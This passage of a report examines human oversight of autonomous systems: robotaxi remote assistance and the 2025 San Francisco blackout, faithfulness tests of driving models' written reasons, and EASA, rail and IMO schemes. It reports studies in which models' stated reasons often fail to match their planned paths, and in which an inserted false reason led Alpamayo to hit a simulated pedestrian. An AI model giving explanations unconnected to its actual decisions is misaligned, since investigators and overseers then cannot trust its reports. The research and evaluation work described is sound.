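Suppose a fallen branch blocks a robotaxi's lane. In the sequence Motional described to Markey, the car stops safely and sends its remote centre a picture of the situation with a proposed plan, such as passing the branch on the left. An agent there can approve the plan or suggest another. Before the car moves, its software checks the surroundings again and won't carry out the manoeuvre if something is in the way. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

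Exchanges between Waymo's cars and its remote agents usually take seconds, and the company wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. The software can also reject an agent's advice or delay acting on it. In one case Waymo filmed, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

This safeguard works well when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect, but less well when the question is how to interpret a scene. In Austin in January 2026, as described earlier, a Waymo car drove past a school bus after an agent wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. The software probably would not have sent the question if it had classified the signals with high confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

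In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. This doubt is fair for questions of this kind, but the case doesn't show that a car would follow advice to drive into a visible obstacle. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. The NTSB found that the agent was in Michigan, so this mistake did not come from Waymo's overseas staff.

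### What the distant person can't see

A driver who receives a takeover request can look over their shoulder or hear a siren. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) points out that remote operators face delay and a narrow field of view, and can't feel the vehicle move or hear its surroundings. Companies can restore some of this information. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see what the car intends to do. Motional's agents get data from the outside cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin, so they wouldn't hear a passenger shout a warning.

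A car's request for remote help has to include things that somebody in the car would already know, such as what is behind the car and how long it has been standing there. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. An agent who gives such directions also needs to know that nobody is under the car, as somebody was in the Cruise crash.

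Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) recommend in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* that people who supervise several drones be told what information a drone had, what it decided and why. A robotaxi's request should also state what the car will do after each possible answer. The Austin car's question identified the problem but gave the agent no warning that "No" would send the car past the bus.

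*LAVQA* (2025) divides the delay into the time the remote agent takes to understand and answer, and the time the network takes to carry the messages. Waymo's median network delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip to the Philippines takes about half a second. If the agent needs five seconds to answer, a cyclist riding at 15 mph moves 37 metres before the advice arrives. Most of that distance comes from the agent's thinking time, so the software has to check the road again whichever country the agent is in.

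Network delay matters far more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 8 metres at 60 mph, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

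### How many cars can one person help?

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose each car needs 30 seconds of help per hour, so that the chance of its needing help at any given moment is 1 in 120. If one agent looked after 43 cars alone, the chance that none needed help would be

(119/120)⁴³ ≈ 0.70

The chance that exactly one car needed help would be about 0.25. That leaves a 0.05 chance that two or more would need the agent at once, or about three minutes in every hour.

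A shared pool almost removes this problem. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, an average of 25 would need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5. All 70 agents would be busy only if the number rose nine standard deviations above the average.

Remote driving needs many more people. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), a simulated company needed one operator for every two lorries to keep the average wait below 20 minutes. That is more than 20 times as many operators per vehicle as Waymo has.

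Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, found remote centres substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. The result held even for a system in which each request occupies many people because the software sends simulations of different possible futures to different operators. The paper also cites evidence that giving several people the same question makes the answer more accurate. A second agent might have caught the Austin mistake, but could also have misread the same picture.

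The pool calculation assumes that cars need help independently of each other, but a single event can make many need it at once. In a hypothetical outage, 800 cars in one city meet dark traffic lights. Each requests help after every two minutes of driving, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 5.7 minutes on average. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for the other 3.7. Avoiding the queue would take at least 160 agents, even without requests from other cities.

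A wider emergency could cause a much worse shortage of remote drivers. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a case in which 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at once but the United States has only 19,072 available, or nearly eight vehicles for each driver.

Remote operators can handle some requests in parallel. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found this feasible within limits at simulated road works, but the operators in the study were alert and refreshed, whereas Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts.

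### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

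Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes stops in ordinary traffic, and one car could stop several times, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and emergency workers had to move two.

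The software could often manage without help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. A request that delays one car by a few seconds is sensible, but when hundreds of cars sent requests together, the resulting queue blocked junctions.

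Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are hard to separate because the software's rule for requesting confirmation determined how many agents Waymo needed.

During the power cut, agents had to answer much the same question repeatedly, though all the requests had one cause. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests. Telling the whole fleet about a blackout is far quicker than answering each car, but it removes a human check at many junctions, so the software has to be right more often.

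When several cars are waiting for help, remote operators need to know which to help first. A car blocking a fire engine needs help sooner than one stopped beside the kerb. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a tool that identifies which vehicles are likely to need attention and explains their planned behaviour to the operator.

Emergency services needed information too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one waited 53 minutes on hold. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. A firefighter beside a stationary robotaxi wants to know whether it is about to move and who can move it. Delseny and colleagues' three audiences (operators, developers and authorities) don't include emergency workers.

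### What companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | Network delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
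| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence and training in American road rules, but not an American licence. Waymo reserves the most complex emergencies, such as collisions, for a team in the United States.

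All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help, but Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while the cars drive more than four million miles. Even if every agent were busy every second, that comes to less than 11 seconds of human attention per mile. At an assumed average of 20 mph, a mile takes three minutes, so a car could have an agent's attention for at most about 6% of its driving time on average. People therefore can't be secretly driving the cars, but the cars could still request help every few miles.

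Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The software has probably become better at passing obstacles, but the percentages are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the cars need less help overall.

### Full autonomy or a form of handover?

The companies argue that their vehicles are fully autonomous because the software always keeps them safe. Aurora wrote that if no remote agent answers, its lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. No human has to notice a problem or take the wheel, which fits SAE's Level 4. On this view, the agent resembles a dispatcher who tells a lorry driver about a closed road.

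Markey's office argues that frequent reliance on remote staff would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. There is a good case for calling the arrangement a handover. When the system reaches the limit of what it can judge, it contacts a person and transfers the decision to them, though it continues to steer.

The consequences of a missing or wrong answer are a better measure of a car's dependence on remote operators than the number of requests it sends. A car that sends a hundred requests a day about litter on its seats is less dependent on people than one that requests permission once a month to pass a school bus.

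When cars in San Francisco got no answer from remote operators, the result was mostly delay and obstruction. Obstruction can also be dangerous. KQED reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The wrong answer about the school bus was more directly dangerous because the car drove past while children were boarding. A robotaxi is therefore fully autonomous when its software can check the advice or stop safely without it. When the car will act on an answer it can't check, the exchange works like a handover.

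If the service is fully autonomous, the main explanation is the one investigators need after an incident. The company has to record the software's question to the remote agent, the pictures the agent saw, the agent's answer and what the software did with it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent was careless or the pictures were too poor to answer from. May Mobility records its agents' screens but doesn't keep the raw data streamed to them. The screen recordings may be enough to reconstruct what an agent saw.

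If the exchange is a handover, the safety case has to cover the agent's understanding. The agent needs the information Delseny and colleagues would give a driver (the situation, the reason for the request, the unsolved problem and the possible actions), as well as whatever a person in the car would see or hear. The company also has to test whether agents answer correctly with that information, including when many requests are waiting. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and an agent with several cars waiting may have to sacrifice one for the other.

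The stricter standard makes sense for any question where a wrong answer could injure someone. A company could avoid some of this burden by limiting how an answer can affect the car's behavior. For example, a car could stay behind a school bus until its own software detects that the signals are off, whatever the agent answers. This would cause some unnecessary waiting, but a single mistaken "No" could no longer send the car past the bus.

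## Can the explanation itself be trusted?

Suppose a car brakes and its screen shows "Braking for a pedestrian". The message is true if there is a pedestrian ahead, and faithful if the software braked because it identified something as a pedestrian. A message can be true without being faithful, or faithful without being true.

| The message is | What is on the road | What made the software brake |
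|---|---|---|
| True and faithful | A pedestrian | The pedestrian |
| True but not faithful | A pedestrian | A shadow across the lane |
| Faithful but not true | A statue | The statue, which the network classified as a pedestrian |
| Neither | Nothing | A shadow across the lane |

A driver can spot a false message by looking at the road, but nobody can tell that way whether a true message gives the system's actual reason for acting.

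### Who needs which

A driver with seven seconds to take over mainly needs the message to be true. If it correctly warns of a pedestrian ahead, the driver can avoid them, whatever caused the software to hand over control.

A supervising driver also has to know what the car will do. If one network draws pedestrians on the screen and another plans the path, the driver may see a marked pedestrian and wrongly conclude that the car will stop. The display therefore has to show the objects that the planning software uses.

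An expert who reviews a decision needs an explanation that is factually true and reflects what the model used. A doctor who has confirmed that the patient's potassium is high still has to know whether the model used it. If the model relied on the patient's age instead, a true remark about potassium would make a poor diagnosis look well founded.

An accident investigator can usually tell from the recordings what was on the road, so it matters more that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the car's decision. If the car braked for a shadow but the company believes it braked for a pedestrian, the company will misjudge the scope of the failure and leave the fault in the whole fleet.

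### Heat maps, counterfactuals and written reasons

Heat maps, like those clinicians saw in the X-ray trial, show in colour which areas of an image influenced the output. They can be made by covering each part of the image in turn and measuring how much the output changes. Suppose a network gives a picture a pedestrian score of 0.92. The score falls to 0.85 when an engineer covers the person's legs, and to 0.31 when the engineer covers the zebra crossing instead. The crossing gets the brightest colour, so the engineer can see that the network might miss people who cross elsewhere. A faster method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly.

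A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. For an input x and a model f, the software looks for the x′ that minimises ‖x − x′‖ while f(x′) ≠ f(x). Suppose a program brakes whenever v/10 − d/5 is above zero, where v is the speed in km/h and d is the distance to an obstacle in metres. At 50 km/h and 20 metres the result is 1, so the car brakes. It would not have braked if the obstacle had been 25 metres away or the car had been going 40 km/h. Both explanations are faithful to the program, but which change is smaller depends on how the designer weighs metres against km/h.

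The smallest change to an image that alters a network's decision is often a pattern of noise too faint for people to see. An explanation based on that noise is accurate, but it doesn't help people understand the network, so researchers usually look for a meaningful change, such as removing a cyclist.

In the newest method, the driving model writes its reasons. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short text and plans a path. It might write that it is moving left because a stopped lorry blocks the right side of the lane. The chip company NVIDIA has released several such models under the name Alpamayo.

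*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained an early version of its Alpamayo model on 700,000 video segments of driving. Human annotators watched the two seconds before a driver acted and noted possible causes. They then watched the next six seconds and wrote a sentence linking the driver's decision to those causes. AI models labelled most of the videos in a similar way. Alpamayo therefore learned to write what an observer would write about somebody else's driving, which is different from reporting its own calculations.

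NVIDIA then rewarded the model when the manoeuvre in the text matched the planned path, and reports that this stage of training improved consistency by 37%. But a model can earn that reward either by following its stated reason or by writing a reason that suits the path it would have planned anyway. The second is possible because the part of Alpamayo that plans the path receives information from the cameras as well as the text. In some other designs, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text, partly because generating text is too slow for real-time driving.

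### How to test faithfulness

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

Testers can check a heat map by blanking out the areas it marks as important. If the map is faithful, this should affect the output more than blanking out other areas of the same size. However, a picture with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

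*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested heat maps for vision-language-action models by altering the texture or geometry of parts of the image or adding patches. The more the map changed, the more the action tended to change, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78, so changes in the map accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the action. The maps are useful to an engineer looking for faults, but they are weak support for a claim about any single decision.

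Another test scrambles the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heat map should look completely different. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced almost the same map as before. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which is why they had looked convincing. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

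For written reasons, researchers can edit the text, feed it back into the model with the same images, and see whether the path changes.

### Editing Alpamayo's reasons

In at least three studies from 2026, researchers edited the reasons generated by Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, and their results differ widely. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real driving. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested what driving models understand, but also edited the reasons for one recorded scene.

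| Study | Edit | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Reversed or changed the stated decision | The path moved by 0.64 m on average, 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Inserted a reason to brake for a car on an empty road | The car had travelled 20 m less after 5.9 seconds |
| Chembu and colleagues | Inserted reasons for contradictory manoeuvres | None |

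The strength of the visual evidence may explain much of the difference. Alpamayo learned from real footage, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues expect this gave the text more influence than it would have on a real road, and they treat their figures as upper bounds. The single scene in *CausalDriveBench* can't show how the model usually behaves. The recordings of real driving are the best evidence, and they suggest that the reason somewhat influences the path, but much less than the cameras do.

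The 19% may make that influence look smaller than it is, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change, while passing a lorry on the other side may require a shift of only two or three metres. Manalu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the paths. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right in 155 scenes, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of them, which is no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. Even so, an investigator could not rely on such a reason to establish the car's planned direction.

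Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. But changing the meaning of its reasons usually affected its path less than deleting them or replacing them with rows of dots, so their meaning apparently had little influence on the path.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern more clearly in a model called ORION. Its stated intention was consistent with its speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. They then shuffled the words of one text that had made the car plan to go more slowly. The shuffled text reduced the planned distance over three seconds by 0.43 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for the original. A string that repeated the single word "depicts" reduced it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore affected the path, but not through its meaning. A certifier who checked only whether reasons and actions matched would have preferred ORION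 to Alpamayo.

Writing out reasons can improve a model's driving even if the reasons are not faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. They compared the driving model Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after its final stage of training. The planned paths often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

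Foutter and colleagues also trained a second model to check whether each step of the reasoning, from the image to the path, follows from the one before. When they rewarded a driving model for passing these checks, it scored 4% higher on faithfulness than with the best existing training method. They point out that a consistent explanation is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since the network may still have chosen the path in some other way.

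### Are the reasons at least true?

For a driver in a hurry, the reasons could still be useful if they described the road correctly. The evidence on this is mixed. Manalu and colleagues edited the object cited in a model's reasons, such as a stopped lorry, out of the image and ran the model again. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the text sometimes described a different manoeuvre even though the path stayed nearly the same.

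Identifying which objects matter is harder than noticing them. In one example from Chembu and colleagues, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The green light lets the car proceed, the pedestrian would matter if they stepped into the road, and the parked car doesn't matter. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about such relationships correctly, while guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, though counting unparseable answers as wrong may have lowered its score. Models that answered well did not drive noticeably better or worse than the others.

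### The danger of a faithful reason

If a written reason controls the car, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulator and repeatedly inserted the false reason that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it wrote its own reasons. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four trials. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect.

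A manufacturer therefore has to choose between a reason that explains the car's behaviour but can cause driving errors, and one that cannot cause errors but does not explain the behaviour either. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions. That would be sensible, but it would make the text less faithful in the situations that investigators care about most.

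Sometimes there will be no written reason to examine. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model that saves computing power during routine driving by writing reasons only when needed. If the model misclassifies a dangerous situation as routine, as in a silent failure, the recording may contain no written reason for the crash. NVIDIA also released a tool that scores the quality of written reasons, but a high score doesn't show that the reason influenced the path.

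Unfaithful reasons might still be useful as an alarm. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the camera images of Alpamayo-R1 in nearly 16,000 tests. When the written reason changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. This doesn't show that the reason moved the path, because the disturbance could have changed both. A car on the road also has no undisturbed image to compare with. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies checking whether the reason and the planned path agree while the car is driving, which doesn't require an undisturbed image.

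### How people react to wrong explanations

Companies are also developing explanations for passengers. *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026) describes a system that explains the car's decisions in real time. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when such explanations are wrong, using a simulated driving study with 232 people.

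Wrong explanations made participants less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanations and more likely to want control. Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower, although it drove identically with right and wrong explanations. The effect was stronger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

A passenger has reason to doubt a car that misdescribes the road only if the description is connected to how the car drives. If a separate program writes the explanations, a wrong one might lead the passenger to take over from a car that is driving well. The opposite mistake, trusting a car that is driving badly, is more worrying. Participants could compare the explanations with what they saw, but a passenger can't tell when an explanation describes the road correctly without giving the car's actual reason for acting. Such an explanation would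 probably increase trust in the car even if it had braked for a shadow. The hospital trials in an earlier section showed that even trained people often accept bad advice that comes with an explanation.

### The case for models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones.

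Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the user can't tell which one. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous convictions. One of her examples uses a few short rules to predict whether somebody will be arrested again, and it is about as accurate as a proprietary tool used in American courts.

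Certifiers can't fully rely on an incomplete explanation, but a complete one would make the network unnecessary because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, a complete causal model could replace it.

But an explanation of one decision doesn't have to imitate the whole model. "The car would not have braked without the pedestrian" can be exactly right, and an engineer can test it by running the model on the same image with the pedestrian removed. Rudin's argument is stronger against explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one than against facts established by experiment.

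The usual reply to Rudin is that people can write a readable rule about previous convictions, but not about the individual pixels of a camera image. An image of 448 by 280 pixels, a size *Alpamayo-R1* gives as an example, contains about 376,000 colour values, none of which means anything by itself. In their comparison of methods, Delseny and colleagues describe linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems, combinations of decision trees as inefficient for images, and neural networks as effective for this kind of data.

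Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with the head of a known species. Using this method, she and her colleagues identified birds almost as accurately as ordinary networks do. Such a network shows which parts it matched, but it measures similarity with features it learned, so a person may not see why two parts count as similar. Recognising a bird in a photograph is also much easier than driving through a busy junction.

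A more practical option is to confine the opaque part of the system to perception. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot whose decisions come from a program that reasons with logical statements and prewritten plans, while neural networks do only narrower jobs such as recognising objects. If a robot in a nuclear waste store turns away from its next stop, the record shows that it believed an obstacle was in the way and that a rule forbids collisions. That explanation is faithful because the belief and the rule produced the decision.

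The operator can also ask why the robot can't go somewhere. The program then tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports which rule blocks it, so an inspector can check the safety rules before the robot enters service. However, the record doesn't explain why the vision network detected an obstacle, and Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system. *Alpamayo-R1* describes driving research moving in the opposite direction, from separate modules for perception and planning to networks that compute the car's motion directly from sensor data.

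### What could satisfy EASA

Objective EXP-17 in EASA's 2024 concept paper is for a company to ensure that the explanation it has specified for each relevant output is valid. A company should provide separate evidence that its explanations are true and that they are faithful.

A developer can show that a system's explanations are true by comparing them with scenes that people have labelled, counting omissions as well as false statements. The scenes need to cover the whole operational design domain, since explanations that are reliable in sunshine may be unreliable in fog.

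A display's faithfulness is easiest to show through its design. If the screen draws the same list of objects that the planning software uses, engineers can verify the connection as they would any other conventional software. This is another advantage of keeping perception and planning separate.

If a network writes its reasons, the company needs experiments to check them. It could take 299 scenes in which the model gives a pedestrian as its reason for braking, remove the pedestrian from each and run the model again. If the car doesn't brake in any of the edited scenes, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the pedestrian was necessary for the braking in at least 99% of such scenes. It would have to repeat the test for other kinds of reasons and after each retraining. None of the published results for Alpamayo comes close to this standard.

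Investigators can run the same kind of test on a recording of an accident. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at a junction, and its written explanation for proceeding is that the light was green. They can change the light to red in the recording and run the software again. If the planned path stays the same, the car's decision did not depend on the light, and the investigators have to look for another cause.

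## Does the scheme hold in aviation, rail, shipping, medicine and nuclear power?

Most of the evidence so far comes from cars. Drivers get little training in automation, often have only seconds to react, and can usually stop if something goes wrong. A pilot has far more training but can't stop in mid-air, and a ship's officer may have 20 minutes to make a decision that a driver has to make in two seconds. If the level of autonomy determines what people need to know, it should do so in these industries too.

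### EASA's six levels

Aviation has the most explicit scheme. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sorted AI into six levels by how people and AI share the work, and estimated how much explanation the user would need at each level.

| Level | Who does what | EASA's example | What the user needs explained during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI improves what the person perceives | A display that picks out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond what existing systems provide |
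| 1B | The AI suggests and the person decides | An assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The AI carries out a fixed share of the tasks | An assistant that prepares the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, including feedback on the AI's actions |
| 2B | The person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate a plan |
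| 3A | The AI works independently, but a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override |
| 3B | The AI works with no user | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

The need for explanation rises from Level 1A to Level 2B because the user's decisions increasingly depend on the AI's. A pilot uses an improved traffic display much like the old one, so EASA relies on its existing rules for cockpit design. A pilot who receives a suggested diversion has to judge whether it is a good one. At Level 2B, the AI might control the speed during a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude. Each affects the other's task, and the pilot can't sensibly object to the AI's plan without knowing the reasons for it.

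At Level 3B there is no user who needs an explanation during the flight, but investigators still need one after an accident. In its 2024 guidance, which covers Levels 1 and 2 in detail, EASA wants an airborne system's data stored in memory that can survive a crash. Investigators should also be able to tell when cooperation between the user and the AI broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at the controls. At Level 3B there would be no such cooperation to reconstruct, so investigators would have to find the whole cause in the machine and the organisations behind it.

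Level 1A is the least convincing part of the table. A pilot can overlook an aircraft that the display omits, just as a driver can overlook a car missing from a dashboard screen. The pilot therefore needs to know at least which kinds of aircraft the AI tends to miss.

### Detail and timing in the cockpit

EASA's objectives EXP-10 to EXP-16 describe what explanations for users should be like. A company must decide which outputs need an explanation for the user (EXP-10) and make each explanation clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). EXP-12 requires the explanation to be relevant, meaning that the user can judge from it whether the AI's decision is appropriate. The explanation might include the AI's goal, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data.

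Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to a more distant airport because of strong crosswinds at the nearest one. If the explanation includes the source of the wind data, the pilot may notice that the report is an hour old and that the control tower has just given a lower figure. A general statement that the distant airport is safer would not have revealed the mistake.

Under EXP-13, an explanation's level of detail should depend on the user's expertise, the situation and the user's general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and anyone in a hurry needs less. Under EXP-14, users can adjust the detail where the system allows it. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, but adjusting detail to trust is riskier than adjusting it to expertise or the situation. Users who trust a system too much are the least likely to check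 its advice, and shorter explanations could make their overreliance worse.

EXP-15 covers when explanations are given, and EXP-16 lets users request an explanation or more detail. EASA gives the example of an AI system that can lower the landing gear. The system should tell the crew beforehand, whether or not they have to acknowledge the message, because the lowered wheels change how the aircraft performs and advance notice avoids startling the crew. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so the system can provide it afterwards.

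An assistant that lowers the landing gear and one that swerves to avoid another aircraft could both belong to Level 2A, but the crew needs the explanation for the landing gear before the action and the explanation for the swerve after it.

### Level 3 in the 2026 draft

At Level 3A in EASA's 2024 table, the user could override the AI when needed but didn't have to watch it all the time. The table did not specify how the user would know when to intervene.

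EASA addressed Level 3 more fully in Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a commentary on the draft's opening chapters, a person at Level 3A intervenes when the system sends an alert. That makes 3A a form of autonomy with handover, so it too needs informative alerts and few false ones.

According to the commentary, EASA would allow Level 3B systems to use "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human. This is meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. But the Act requires that people be able to understand and stop a high-risk system, and adding more software doesn't give them that ability. The approach seems easier to defend if people regularly check how well the overseeing system works and can ground the aircraft when that system fails.

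A remote user is not necessarily an effective safeguard. In September 2026 EASA suggested that aviation authorities check whether the human role a company describes is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis that found 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for large American drones, compared with about one for crewed aircraft. Badly designed displays and controls on the ground were among the leading causes. Drones of that period also had much less reliable equipment, so distance from the pilot explains only part of the gap.

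### Driverless metros

Railways grade automation mainly by what staff still have to do on the train. At grade of automation 1 (GoA 1), a driver controls the train while a protection system enforces speed limits and signals. At GoA 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver in the cab watches the track. At GoA 3, an attendant travels on the train without having to watch the track, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. At GoA 4, as on line 14 of the Paris Métro, the train needs no staff on board.

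Staff in a control centre can stop a GoA 4 train, but usually not in time to save someone who has fallen onto the track. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1.3 m/s² needs about 190 metres and 17 seconds to stop, even if staff react immediately. Metros therefore rely on tunnels, fences and often platform doors to keep people away. This protection also makes the software's task much easier, because the software has to track the trains but doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, so conventional programs can handle most of the task.

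That makes failures easier to explain. On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. Investigators found a broken wire in the circuit that carried the direction of travel to the motors. Without that signal, the motor controller kept the previous direction, although the rest of the control system had registered the change. Engineers could tell from the circuit design which other trains were at risk, since any train with the same circuit could reverse if the same wire broke.

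Stopping is usually safe for a metro train, but not during a fire in a tunnel. If the train can still move, it should normally continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. If it can't, control centre staff have to organise an evacuation, and they need to know where the train and the fire are and which way the smoke is moving. So a GoA 4 metro, which has no operator for ordinary driving decisions, still needs well-informed people for emergencies.

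### Ships under the IMO's new code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

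The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), effectively rules out full autonomy. Every ship must have a human master, who may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. The crew or remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control.

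How much time is ample depends on where the people are and what they are doing. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, propose a simple condition for leaving a ship unattended. They call the longest time an operator needs to understand the situation and take control the maximum response time, T_MR. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is how far ahead the system can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. The ship may sail unattended only while

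T_DL > T_MR

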